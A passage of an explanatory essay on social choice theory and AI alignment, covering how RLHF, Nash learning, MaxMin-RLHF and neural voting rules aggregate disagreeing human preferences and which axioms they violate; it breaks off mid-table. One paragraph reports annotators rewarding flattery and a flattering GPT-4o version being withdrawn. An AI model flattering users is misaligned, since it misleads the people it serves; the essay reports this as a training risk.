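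In the main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would prefer the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an equal split.

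A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow the policy. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, it gives her the whole cake whatever the colour. If her weight is below one-third, it gives Bob the whole cake, and if her weight is in between, it splits the cake. At exactly one-third or two-thirds it is indifferent between two of these options, but Critch and Russell prove that it still cannot match the policy. To be Pareto optimal by its owners' own beliefs, an agent must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 90 per cent and she gets the cake.

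The weights shift over time, as they did for members with different discount factors, but here they move towards the better predictor instead of the more patient member.

By the no-betting test, the policy is spurious. Alice gains only if the probability of red is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third. Under any shared belief, their expected utilities add up to 30, compared with 40 for an equal split. One of them is certain to get no cake because of a wrong guess about a colour.

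Desai and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent on a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed each move fails with a probability of 0.2. When every move succeeded, the agent set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second owner would have expected eight successes in a row about 17 per cent of the time, so that owner lost control on fairly modest evidence. When moves could fail, a single failure permanently reduced the first owner's weight to zero, because that owner had thought failure impossible.

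Desai and colleagues recognise that the losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. In their simulation, the gain an owner could still expect fell sharply once the bet went against them. The simulation did not test whether real owners would keep to the deal.

Critch and Russell's best argument for such agents is that they make sharing more attractive. If two countries cannot agree on a policy for a joint AI system, they may race to build their own and neglect safety. Each is more likely to accept a policy it expects to be worth 27 than one it expects to be worth 20. The argument assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out easy mistakes like the one with the urn. It also depends on the loser accepting the result, and countries have more at stake than people sharing a cake.

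### Unanimity and individual rights

The Pareto condition can conflict with personal liberty even when everyone knows all the facts. In Sen's example of the prude and his lewd neighbour, it clashed with each man's control over his own reading. Sen's general theorem, from 1970, shows that no rule can always choose an option, whatever people's preferences are, and meet both the Pareto condition and "minimal liberalism", which requires that at least two people each have some pair of options over which their own preference is decisive. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives.

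Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF. Two people comparing outputs for a developer consider three statements about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, and its agenda is too complicated for either label. The first person ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". In Mishra's version, the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist", but these rankings cause no conflict, because the output "not fascist" respects both people's rights and no other output is better for both.

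A conflict does arise if the second person dislikes evasion most of all and ranks the statements "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated":

| Required ranking | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Complicated" above "fascist" | The first person's protected choice |
| "Not fascist" above "complicated" | The second person's protected choice |
| "Fascist" above "not fascist" | Both prefer it |

Every statement now ranks below another, so the rule has nothing left to choose.

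Mishra concludes that no democratic use of RLHF can respect the private preferences of all users, and that developers should build models for narrower groups and publish their voting rules. Publishing the rules is useful whether or not the theorem applies. The larger claim, that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, goes further than the proof. Sen's theorem shows only that some patterns of preference make a conflict unavoidable. Two people are enough to produce such a pattern, so narrower groups help only if they avoid those patterns.

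Giving each user a separate answer seems a more direct solution, and it works if users care only about their own answers. The conflict can return if they care more about what other people are told, as it does with the prude and his neighbour, each of whom cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

A defender of the Pareto condition can say that the two men should be free to agree that the prude reads the book and the neighbour doesn't. Both would prefer this to exercising their rights, and it seems odd to protect people's liberty by blocking something they both want. But choosing a deal is different from having a rule impose the same result because their rankings happen to agree. The men also have different reasons for their preference, since the prude wants to keep the book from his neighbour, while the neighbour likes the thought of the prude having to read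 it. Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can occur without any uncertainty, and this looks like a case of it.

### When the number of people varies

All the cases so far involve a fixed set of people. When the number of people is fixed, total and average welfare always give the same ranking, so they pass and fail the same tests. Their rankings can differ when a decision affects how many people will exist. The Pareto condition is then of little help, because some people have a welfare level in one outcome and none in the other.

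Ranking populations by total welfare leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks as better. If a welfare of 1 makes a life barely worth living, then 200,000 people at that level, with a total of 200,000, rank above a thousand people with a welfare of 100 each, whose total is 100,000.

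Average welfare avoids this, but it can rank adding one miserable person above adding a hundred people with good lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. If the thousand happy people are joined by a hundred others with a welfare of 50, the average falls to about 95.5. If they are instead joined by one person with a welfare of −10, whose life is worse than no life at all, the average falls only to about 99.9.

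Subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total doesn't solve both problems. If the amount is 10, the two hundred thousand barely worthwhile lives lower the total. But adding a hundred people with a welfare of 5 also lowers it, by 500, while adding one person with a welfare of −10 lowers it by only 20.

Defenders of the total can reply that people's intuitions about enormous populations are unreliable. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists jointly argued in 2021 that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The best defence of the average is that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would choose the society with the highest average. But this assumes that the person will exist whichever society they choose, which is in doubt when the number of people varies.

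## Theorems on training AI from people's comparisons

Welfare functions take as input a number for each person's welfare. Developers training a language model to give answers people like usually have only comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. RLHF turns many such picks into a single score for each possible answer.

Training AI from people's comparisons is ordinary measurement if each answer has a single true quality that everyone perceives imperfectly. Disagreement is then noise, and more data will average it out. But if people disagree because they want different things, the same calculation acts as a choice rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about the calculation when it is treated as a choice rule.

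### From comparisons to a trained model

In the first stage of RLHF, human annotators compare answers. The developer then trains a reward model to predict their choices by giving each answer y a score r(y). The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when y scores 1 point higher than z, and 95 per cent when y scores 3 points higher.

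Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss. This term is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower, so confident mistakes add the most.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the idealised theory, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k·r(y)), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but gives the same result in this theory.

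### The link with the Borda count

A reward model that learns from unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. The theory starts from this simplified case, whereas real reward models learn from comparisons of relatively few answers and have to generalise to the rest.

Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose the developer draws the answers to compare at random from a fixed source. The Borda score of y is then its average win rate, which is the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly drawn rival. To prove the link, consider what happens if r(y) rises slightly. For each rival z, the loss changes in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the smallest possible loss, these changes must cancel out across all the rivals, because otherwise moving r(y) would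 still improve the fit. So for every answer y:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z) = Borda score of y

The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation in 1929 for cases where the Bradley–Terry model holds. Anderson and colleagues stated the general result in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2024.

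*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same preferences gives red a score of about 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
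|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction in the table is wrong, but the predictions for each colour average to the correct win rate. Red's actual win rates are 40 and 100 per cent and its predicted rates are 58 and 82 per cent, so both pairs average 70 per cent.

Later training can magnify a small lead. If the original language model outputs each colour equally often and k is 1, the trained model outputs "red" 51 per cent of the time and "blue" 38 per cent. If k is 10, it outputs "red" about 95 per cent of the time.

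Many developers replace each split of opinion with the majority's preference before they train the reward model. The ranking then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many one-on-one majority contests each answer wins. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. In the earlier election with 21 voters, Copeland's rule would also elect C instead of the Borda winner, B. Copeland's rule ignores margins, so a vote of three to two counts as much as five to nothing.

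### Majority favourites and near-copies

Three of the five people put blue first, yet standard RLHF favours red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure to respect the majority. A defender of Borda can answer that red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics complain that it favours bland ones for the same reason.

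The effect of green is harder to defend. If nobody had suggested green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call green an irrelevant alternative, but it also resembles a slightly inferior copy of red, because all five people rank it immediately below red. If the third colour had instead been navy, and everyone had ranked it immediately below blue, blue would have won with 8 points to red's 4. The winner therefore depends on which colour has an inferior copy in the comparison.

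Language models produce near-copies all the time, since one answer can appear in many wordings. How many wordings enter the comparisons depends largely on how the developer samples and filters them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a weighted loss:

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

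The first sum runs over all pairs of different answers. The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. The last term, where λ > 0, keeps the scores from growing too large.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of people prefer blue to red, 90 per cent prefer red to yellow and 75 per cent prefer blue to yellow. Blue's win rates add up to 1.35 and red's to 1.30, so blue comes first. Adding a near-copy of yellow changes these sums to 2.10 for blue and 2.20 for red, which puts red first. With the weighted loss, the two yellows share the weight that one yellow had, so blue stays ahead.

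Developers have to choose how the method measures the similarity between two answers. The method's guarantee also requires that small changes to an answer change people's preferences only slightly, so that people split almost evenly between near-copies. The five people don't meet this condition, because all of them prefer red to green. If blue has half the weight and red and green have a quarter each, the weighted loss still puts red first, with a weighted win rate of 0.575 to blue's 0.55. These rates count a comparison of a colour with itself as a tie.

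### Answers that everyone prefers

The Borda count meets the Pareto condition, so a reward model that sets each answer's score independently does too. Real reward models compute all their scores from one shared set of parameters, and as a result they can violate the condition. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for models in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

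The core of the counterexample needs only two features. Suppose two-thirds of people rate an answer by adding the values of its two features. The others dislike the first feature and ignore the second.

| Answer | Features | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

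The groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders. The best fit to this disagreement gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of about zero. Everyone prefers D to C, but D has slightly less of the first feature, so its reward is lower. (In the full construction, A and B have near-copies too, which keeps the fit almost unchanged when D joins.)

The difference between A and C is a hundred times as large as the difference between D and C, so ranking D and C wrongly adds very little to the loss. If D's score could be set independently, training could correct the mistake without affecting anything else. Here, training would have to change the weight of a feature, which would also change the scores of A and B.

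Ge and colleagues prove that a wide range of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate the Pareto condition, which requires ranking one option above another when everyone prefers it. The same losses can also violate a majority condition, because training may not pick the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the reward model can produce it. Using only the majority's view of each pair fixes the majority condition, but the Pareto condition can still fail. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both, called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds the ranking directly instead of minimising a loss, so developers would have to change how they train reward models to use it.

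Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a more flexible reward model is not enough to guarantee the Pareto condition. They find violations for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units and suitable limits on parameter size. They conjecture that the result extends to the transformer networks behind language models.

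The theorems' counterexamples use more answers when the model is more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible model may therefore avoid violations when the set of answers is small. The theorems prove that violations exist but don't estimate how often real training produces them.

Hollender and Kraiczy also consider changing the data instead of the model. Pairs influence training most when their features differ greatly or differ in a direction that many other pairs share. A weighted-sum reward model meets the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference has the same length, and at least two people judge by different standards. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference, but they may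 have to reweight comparisons or collect more of them to cover the directions evenly.

The majority condition can fail even with such ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because the condition would make the reward model switch from one group's standard to the other's when the second group grew from 49 to 51 per cent. A compromise between the two standards may serve people better.

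### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Comparisons show which answer a person prefers, but not how much better it is for them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always delivers the highest achievable average, while one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of it.

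In the model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each answer. A person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how sharply people discriminate. People choose almost at random when β is near zero, and nearly always choose the answer with higher utility when β is large, even if the difference is small. If a person picks their worst answer (utility 0) over their best (utility 1) only 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6.

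People choose more consistently when more is at stake, so comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough to guarantee finding the answer with the highest average value. With β at 4.6, suppose 19 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 81 per cent value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks the other answer about 61 per cent of the time. Overall, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the win rates do not distinguish A from the rest, even though A is worth 0.19 to the average person and the others only 0.08.

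Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). This bound is about 2.34 when β is 4.6, so no method can guarantee more than about 43 per cent of the best average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, explained below, achieves this bound.

RLHF does worse. If the language model is free to move away from its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most with the square of β. At β = 4.6, the upper limit is about 5.5. If the model must stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

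For example, suppose β is 4.6 and 96 per cent of people value answer c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4 per cent value b at 1 and a and c at 0. The average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b. But b wins 4.9 per cent of comparisons against c, while a wins only 4.6 per cent, because the minority reliably picks b over c. If c appears in comparisons several hundred times as often as a or b, the reward model ranks b above a. This does no harm if the language model can give answer c. But if it almost never gave c originally and has to stay close to its original behaviour, it is effectively choosing between a and b, and it picks b, which has the lower average utility.

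This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model usually gives. It is an open question how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the two match. If the developer chooses pairs so that the choice of one answer affects which answer it is paired with, the distortion has no limit.

The results without a closeness requirement also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' picks. The top model can be worth considerably less to the average user than one below it. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that the leaderboard compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, because the choice of pairs can affect the ranking.

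To measure a method's distortion, Gölz and colleagues fix in advance how far the method may move the language model, then compare the result with the best model within that distance. In a footnote, they reject using the distance the method actually moved the model. Under that definition, a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 1, because it would be compared only with the original model.

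In practice, developers penalise distance instead of fixing a limit. For this version of Nash learning, the guarantee compares the trained model with models that have moved no further than it has. A method that left the model unchanged would also satisfy that guarantee. The result therefore shows that Nash learning uses the distance the model moves reasonably well, but not that the model moves far enough to help anyone.

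### Lotteries and the worst-off group

A reward model has to put all answers in one order, even when majority preferences form a cycle. A maximal lottery instead assigns each answer a probability, so that on average at least as many people prefer an answer drawn from it as prefer one drawn from any other lottery. In the simplest majority cycle, with three people and three answers, each answer gets a probability of one-third.

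If the majorities differ in size, so do the probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then picks A about 57 per cent of the time, C 29 per cent and B 14 per cent. A does best because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three.

Under maximal lotteries, an answer that beats every other by a majority gets all the probability, so the five people get blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for the rule based on properties like this. It also meets a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives adapted to rules that choose by chance. Exact copies of an answer don't affect how often the rule chooses other answers, but Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies can, however close they are.

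In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, the developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, without reducing the prediction to a score for each answer. The language model then competes against versions of itself and wins when people are predicted to prefer its answer. Training aims for a version that no rival is expected to beat more than half the time. If the set of answers is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, that version's probabilities of giving each answer form a maximal lottery. Developers normally add such a penalty, which pulls the result back towards the original model's behavior.

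Both methods can leave a minority with nothing. To address this, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The table compares the methods for the five people, assuming that the language model can move freely and that each person values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.5 and a last choice at 0.

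| Method | Answer | Each of the two | Each of the three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| RLHF on majority labels | Blue | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | Blue | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Red ⅔ of the time, blue ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

RLHF has the best average here, although Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee. The Borda count does well when people's choices are evenly spaced in value. If the two people who prefer red valued it at only 0.1 and the three others at 0, blue would have the higher average.

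MaxMin-RLHF equalises expected rewards, so the earlier question of whether fairness in expectation is enough applies here too. A user who asks once still gets either red or blue. The method also does not weight groups by size, so a very small group can have as much influence as a large one. Finally, it needs rewards that are comparable between groups. The minimum depends on where the zero of each group's scores is set, and comparisons within a group do not determine that.

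The comparisons may also lack the required information. Halpern and colleagues describe an answer that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the minimum and Nash welfare are both higher for the first answer. If each person makes only one comparison, each answer wins half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person contain enough information to tell such cases apart. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also help, and the time someone takes to decide may show how strongly they feel.

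### When majorities prevail and when they cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that standard RLHF follows pairwise majorities, and selects a majority favourite if one exists, when a single person labels each comparison. The Borda theorem instead assumes that training uses the exact split of opinion on every pair. A single label records only a win or a loss, as a majority label does, but it may come from someone in the minority. In the five-person example, a random person would choose red over blue 40 per cent of the time.

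Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues, which they summarise as showing that the probability of a majority cycle in annotators' preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This cannot be true of every population. A hundred copies of each of the five people would produce no cycle, and neither would any odd number of people whose opinions fit Black's left-to-right pattern. The result must therefore depend on assumptions about how opinions vary, and whether real annotators meet them has to be checked with data.

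Dong and colleagues' own theorem concerns how much detail a reward model is given about each answer. In their example, two-thirds of people prefer the first of three answers to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To predict these shares, a reward model would have to score each answer about 0.69 higher than the next one in the cycle. The first answer's score would then have to be about 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. If the model is given only a feature that the first and third answers share, it has to give them the same score, which hides the cycle.

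The theorem splits the avoidable loss into two parts, one from differences the model cannot detect between answers and the other from disagreements that no single score can fit. More detail reduces the first part but can increase the second. Dong and colleagues tested this on made-up data and on three sets of real preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The two parts moved in opposite directions as expected, and the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

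This is weak evidence that developers should hide details from reward models. A model given more detail can still compute any score that a model given less could, so extra detail cannot make the best possible fit worse. The higher totals presumably come from limits on the scoring method or the training. Hiding the details that reveal a cycle also does not settle the disagreement behind it.

### Preferences as a proxy for values

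All these results assume that people's picks should be respected, but people can prefer an answer for reasons they would not endorse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new lump needs a doctor's attention, and every annotator prefers a soothing answer to an accurate but alarming one. The Pareto condition then requires the reward model to rank the soothing answer first. Annotators may also reward flattery, a risk that became widely known when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object more generally that preferences do not fully capture what human values mean. Someone who values honesty, for example, is committed to more than a set of choices between pairs of answers.

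Defenders of comparisons can reply that people recognise a good answer much more easily than they define one. They can also keep the method and ask annotators a better question. An annotator who has to judge honesty has less reason to choose the soothing answer. Anthropic, for example, has asked annotators to judge answers by stated principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its later method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons.

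Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing such principles for a whole population is itself a way of combining preferences. The principles can also conflict, so someone has to weigh them against each other. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so the theorem of Ge and colleagues applies again. A reward model trained on comparisons by helpfulness and toxicity can therefore score an answer above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

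## Experiments with neural networks and language models that vote

The theorems on reward models prove that training can violate an axiom, but they don't show how often it does, which experiments can measure. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) trained small neural networks to act as voting rules and measured separately how often each network elected the right candidates and how often its choices met the axioms.

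### Networks that imitate voting rules

Each network takes in every voter's ranking and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Every candidate who scores above 0.5 wins, so an election can have several winners. In the first experiment, the networks learned from sample elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates. The winners in these examples were determined by plurality (which elects the candidate with the most first places), the Borda count or Copeland's rule.

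Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared three network designs. A multilayer perceptron takes all the rankings as one long list of numbers. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, takes them as a grid. A word-embedding classifier converts each ranking into a list of numbers, as if it were a word, and averages these lists before selecting the winners. Averaging discards the order of the voters, so this "averaging network" always satisfies anonymity.

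A computer generated the electorates in four ways. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, regardless of how other voters rank the candidates. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings scatter around a shared reference ranking. In the Euclidean model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. In the urn model, each voter draws a ranking from an urn and adds extra copies of it, so later voters tend to repeat earlier rankings. The main results were similar for all four.

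Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested each axiom on a sample of 400 elections to which it applied. Neutrality, for example, requires that candidates' names make no difference, so if two candidates swap places on every ballot, they must swap places in the result. The experimenters renamed the candidates 50 times in each election and counted the election as a failure if even one renaming changed the outcome.

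In one case, the averaging network imitated plurality with 95.4 per cent accuracy but met neutrality in only about 80 per cent of elections, although plurality always meets it. The other two designs also violated anonymity, often by a wide margin. Every network met the Pareto condition in every election sampled.

The neutrality test is harder than the accuracy test because a network has to pass it 50 times in a row. If the averaging network made mistakes at random in 4.6 per cent of cases, only about 9 per cent of elections would pass all 50 renamings. Its much higher score suggests that its mistakes cluster in certain elections, probably the close ones. This is better than making mistakes at random, but people have the most reason to question whether the count was fair when an election is close.

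A network trained to imitate one voting rule can also end up closer to a different one. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe an earlier experiment by Burka and colleagues, who trained a perceptron on plurality elections with three candidates and seven voters. Its choices matched plurality's 86 per cent of the time and the Borda count's 95 per cent.

In their second experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether a network that violates an axiom improves when it is trained on examples of that axiom. They took sample elections, renamed the candidates or reordered the voters, and added the altered copies to the training data. They compared the result with training on the same number of new elections. The altered copies did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity, and for two of the network designs they almost always gave a lower neutrality score than new elections did. The copies did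 reduce the number of new elections needed, as two of the designs were nearly as accurate when only a tenth of their examples were new elections and the rest were renamed copies.

### Networks trained on the axioms alone

In the third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou turned each axiom into a penalty and trained the networks to minimize the penalties rather than to imitate a rule. The Pareto penalty, for instance, adds up the scores of all candidates whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. A network could avoid this penalty by electing nobody, so the researchers added a penalty for having no winner.

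The averaging network got the best results. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained it using only penalties for electing nobody, violating the Pareto condition and violating the Condorcet condition, which requires a rule to elect the majority favourite alone whenever there is one. They made it neutral by running it on every renaming of the candidates, up to 120 for five candidates, and averaging the scores. The table gives the percentage of elections in which each rule met each axiom under impartial culture.

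| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Borda count | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland's rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Stable Voting (2023) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Averaging network, made neutral | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
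| Perceptron, all five penalties except neutrality | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |

The network does better than the Borda count on every axiom that Borda does not fully satisfy. It performs about as well as Stable Voting, the best of the 16 known rules in the comparison, and slightly better when the test is repeated five times. It is also a new rule, since its winners differed from those of each of the five most similar rules in at least 9 per cent of elections.

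In one election with eight voters and five candidates, the network elected candidate a with a score of 0.51, while b scored 0.49. The Borda count elects b by 21 points to 20. Four voters prefer a to b and four prefer b to a, so either choice is defensible. But if b asked why they lost, the only explanation available would be that their score was just below one half.

### Whether a high axiom score makes a rule good

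The average in the table depends heavily on which axioms the experimenters chose. All the established rules score 100 on anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition, so their order depends on the other two columns. Independence accounts for much of the difference between their averages, and Mackie objected that independence excludes relevant information. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to prefer Stable Voting to Borda for its higher independence score.

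Averaging also lets a bad voting rule make up for failing some axioms by satisfying others. A dictatorship scores 100 on neutrality, the Pareto condition and independence, so its average is at least 60 even if it always fails the other two.

The five axioms do not include resistance to strategic voting. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a 2025 study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained networks to cast dishonest ballots in elections with up to six candidates and 21 voters. Networks that were large enough learned to gain from such ballots under every voting rule in the study, even when their only information was which candidate would win each one-on-one contest.

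More training on the chosen axioms does not necessarily help either. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou kept training the averaging network, it eventually elected the majority favourite every time, but its independence score fell from 46 to about 35 per cent. They then added a penalty for violating independence, and the score fell to about 32. The average over all five axioms dropped from 88.7 to 86.3.

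Even a perfect score covers only the elections sampled. A rule that passes 400 random tests could still fail in about one election in 130, by the usual 95 per cent standard. Strategic voters or an unusual electorate might make such failures much more common. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that constraints of this kind "may fail silently", and give an example from auctions. Developers train auction networks to minimise what a bidder could gain by lying, which they estimate by searching for profitable lies. If the search is weak, the network looks safe in training, but a better search later finds profitable lies.

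Building an axiom into a network's design avoids this problem. The averaging network satisfies anonymity in every election, including unsampled ones, because it never receives the order of the voters. Its design does not guarantee that it satisfies the Pareto condition, even though its Pareto score was perfect.

These experiments used artificial ballots and networks small enough to train on a laptop. They show that accurate imitation of past decisions is poor evidence that a system follows the principles behind them. Large reward models have very different inputs and training, so these results cannot be used to estimate how often such models break the same axioms.

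### Judging single decisions

In all these tests, an axiom is a property of a whole rule. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, argue that people also need axioms for single decisions, because they usually have to judge or explain decisions rather than whole rules. In their framework, a decision consists of the ballots, the rule and the outcome.

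"The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" and "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" require different evidence. Anyone who has the ballots and the result can check whether there is an alternative that everyone prefers to the outcome. Checking the rule requires knowing what it would have chosen with other ballots. A decision can meet the requirement on outcomes and still violate the one on rules, because a bad rule can produce a Pareto-optimal outcome for some sets of ballots.

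A system that learns from past decisions cannot distinguish two axioms that allow the same outcomes if its training data contain only ballots and outcomes. This is true even if the data include every possible set of ballots, and even if one axiom is about results and the other about procedure.

The voting rule a person wants can depend on who wins or who votes. Abramowitz and Mattei give the example of a researcher who wants plurality voting to choose the best paper at a conference, unless the researcher's own paper wins, in which case any rule is acceptable. Someone else might want unanimity if a particular person votes and majority rule otherwise.

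Demands like these can lead to what Abramowitz and Mattei call the decision-evaluation paradox, in which someone follows an axiom in every case, yet the resulting decisions violate it. Suppose a club's constitution says, "In summer, use the rule 'always choose A'. In winter, use the rule 'always choose B'." A secretary who obeys it chooses A in summer and B in winter. The secretary's rule is therefore "A in summer, B in winter", which the constitution does not approve in either season. In summer, for example, it calls for "always choose A", a rule that would choose A in winter too.

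Their more realistic case is an instruction to use Copeland's rule if there is a majority favourite and the Borda count if there isn't. Following it amounts to using a third rule, known as Black's rule. Suppose a voter insists on the Borda count, and the group elects the Borda winner because there is no majority favourite. Telling the voter that the group uses the Borda count would still be misleading, because the group would have elected a majority favourite if there had been one, even if the Borda count favoured someone else.

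Most axioms in voting theory concern only the rule, or only the ballots and the outcome, and the paradox cannot arise for them. The paradox also depends on a strict view of what it means to use a rule. A defender of the club's constitution can say that it plainly meant "choose A in summer and B in winter" and that the secretary complied. Rewording the axiom this way removes the paradox, but the defender can then no longer claim that the group used either of the rules named in the axiom.

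That claim matters when a system explains its decisions. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, two rank them B, A, C, D, and the published result is B, A, C, D. Because of Arrow's theorem, three critics might each insist on a different pair out of the Pareto condition, independence and the ban on dictators. A dishonest official could satisfy all three critics:

| What the critic wants | What the official claims the rule is |
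|---|---|
| Pareto condition and independence | "Copy the second voter's ranking" |
| Independence and no dictator | "Always return B, A, C, D" |
| Pareto condition and no dictator | "Use the Borda count" |

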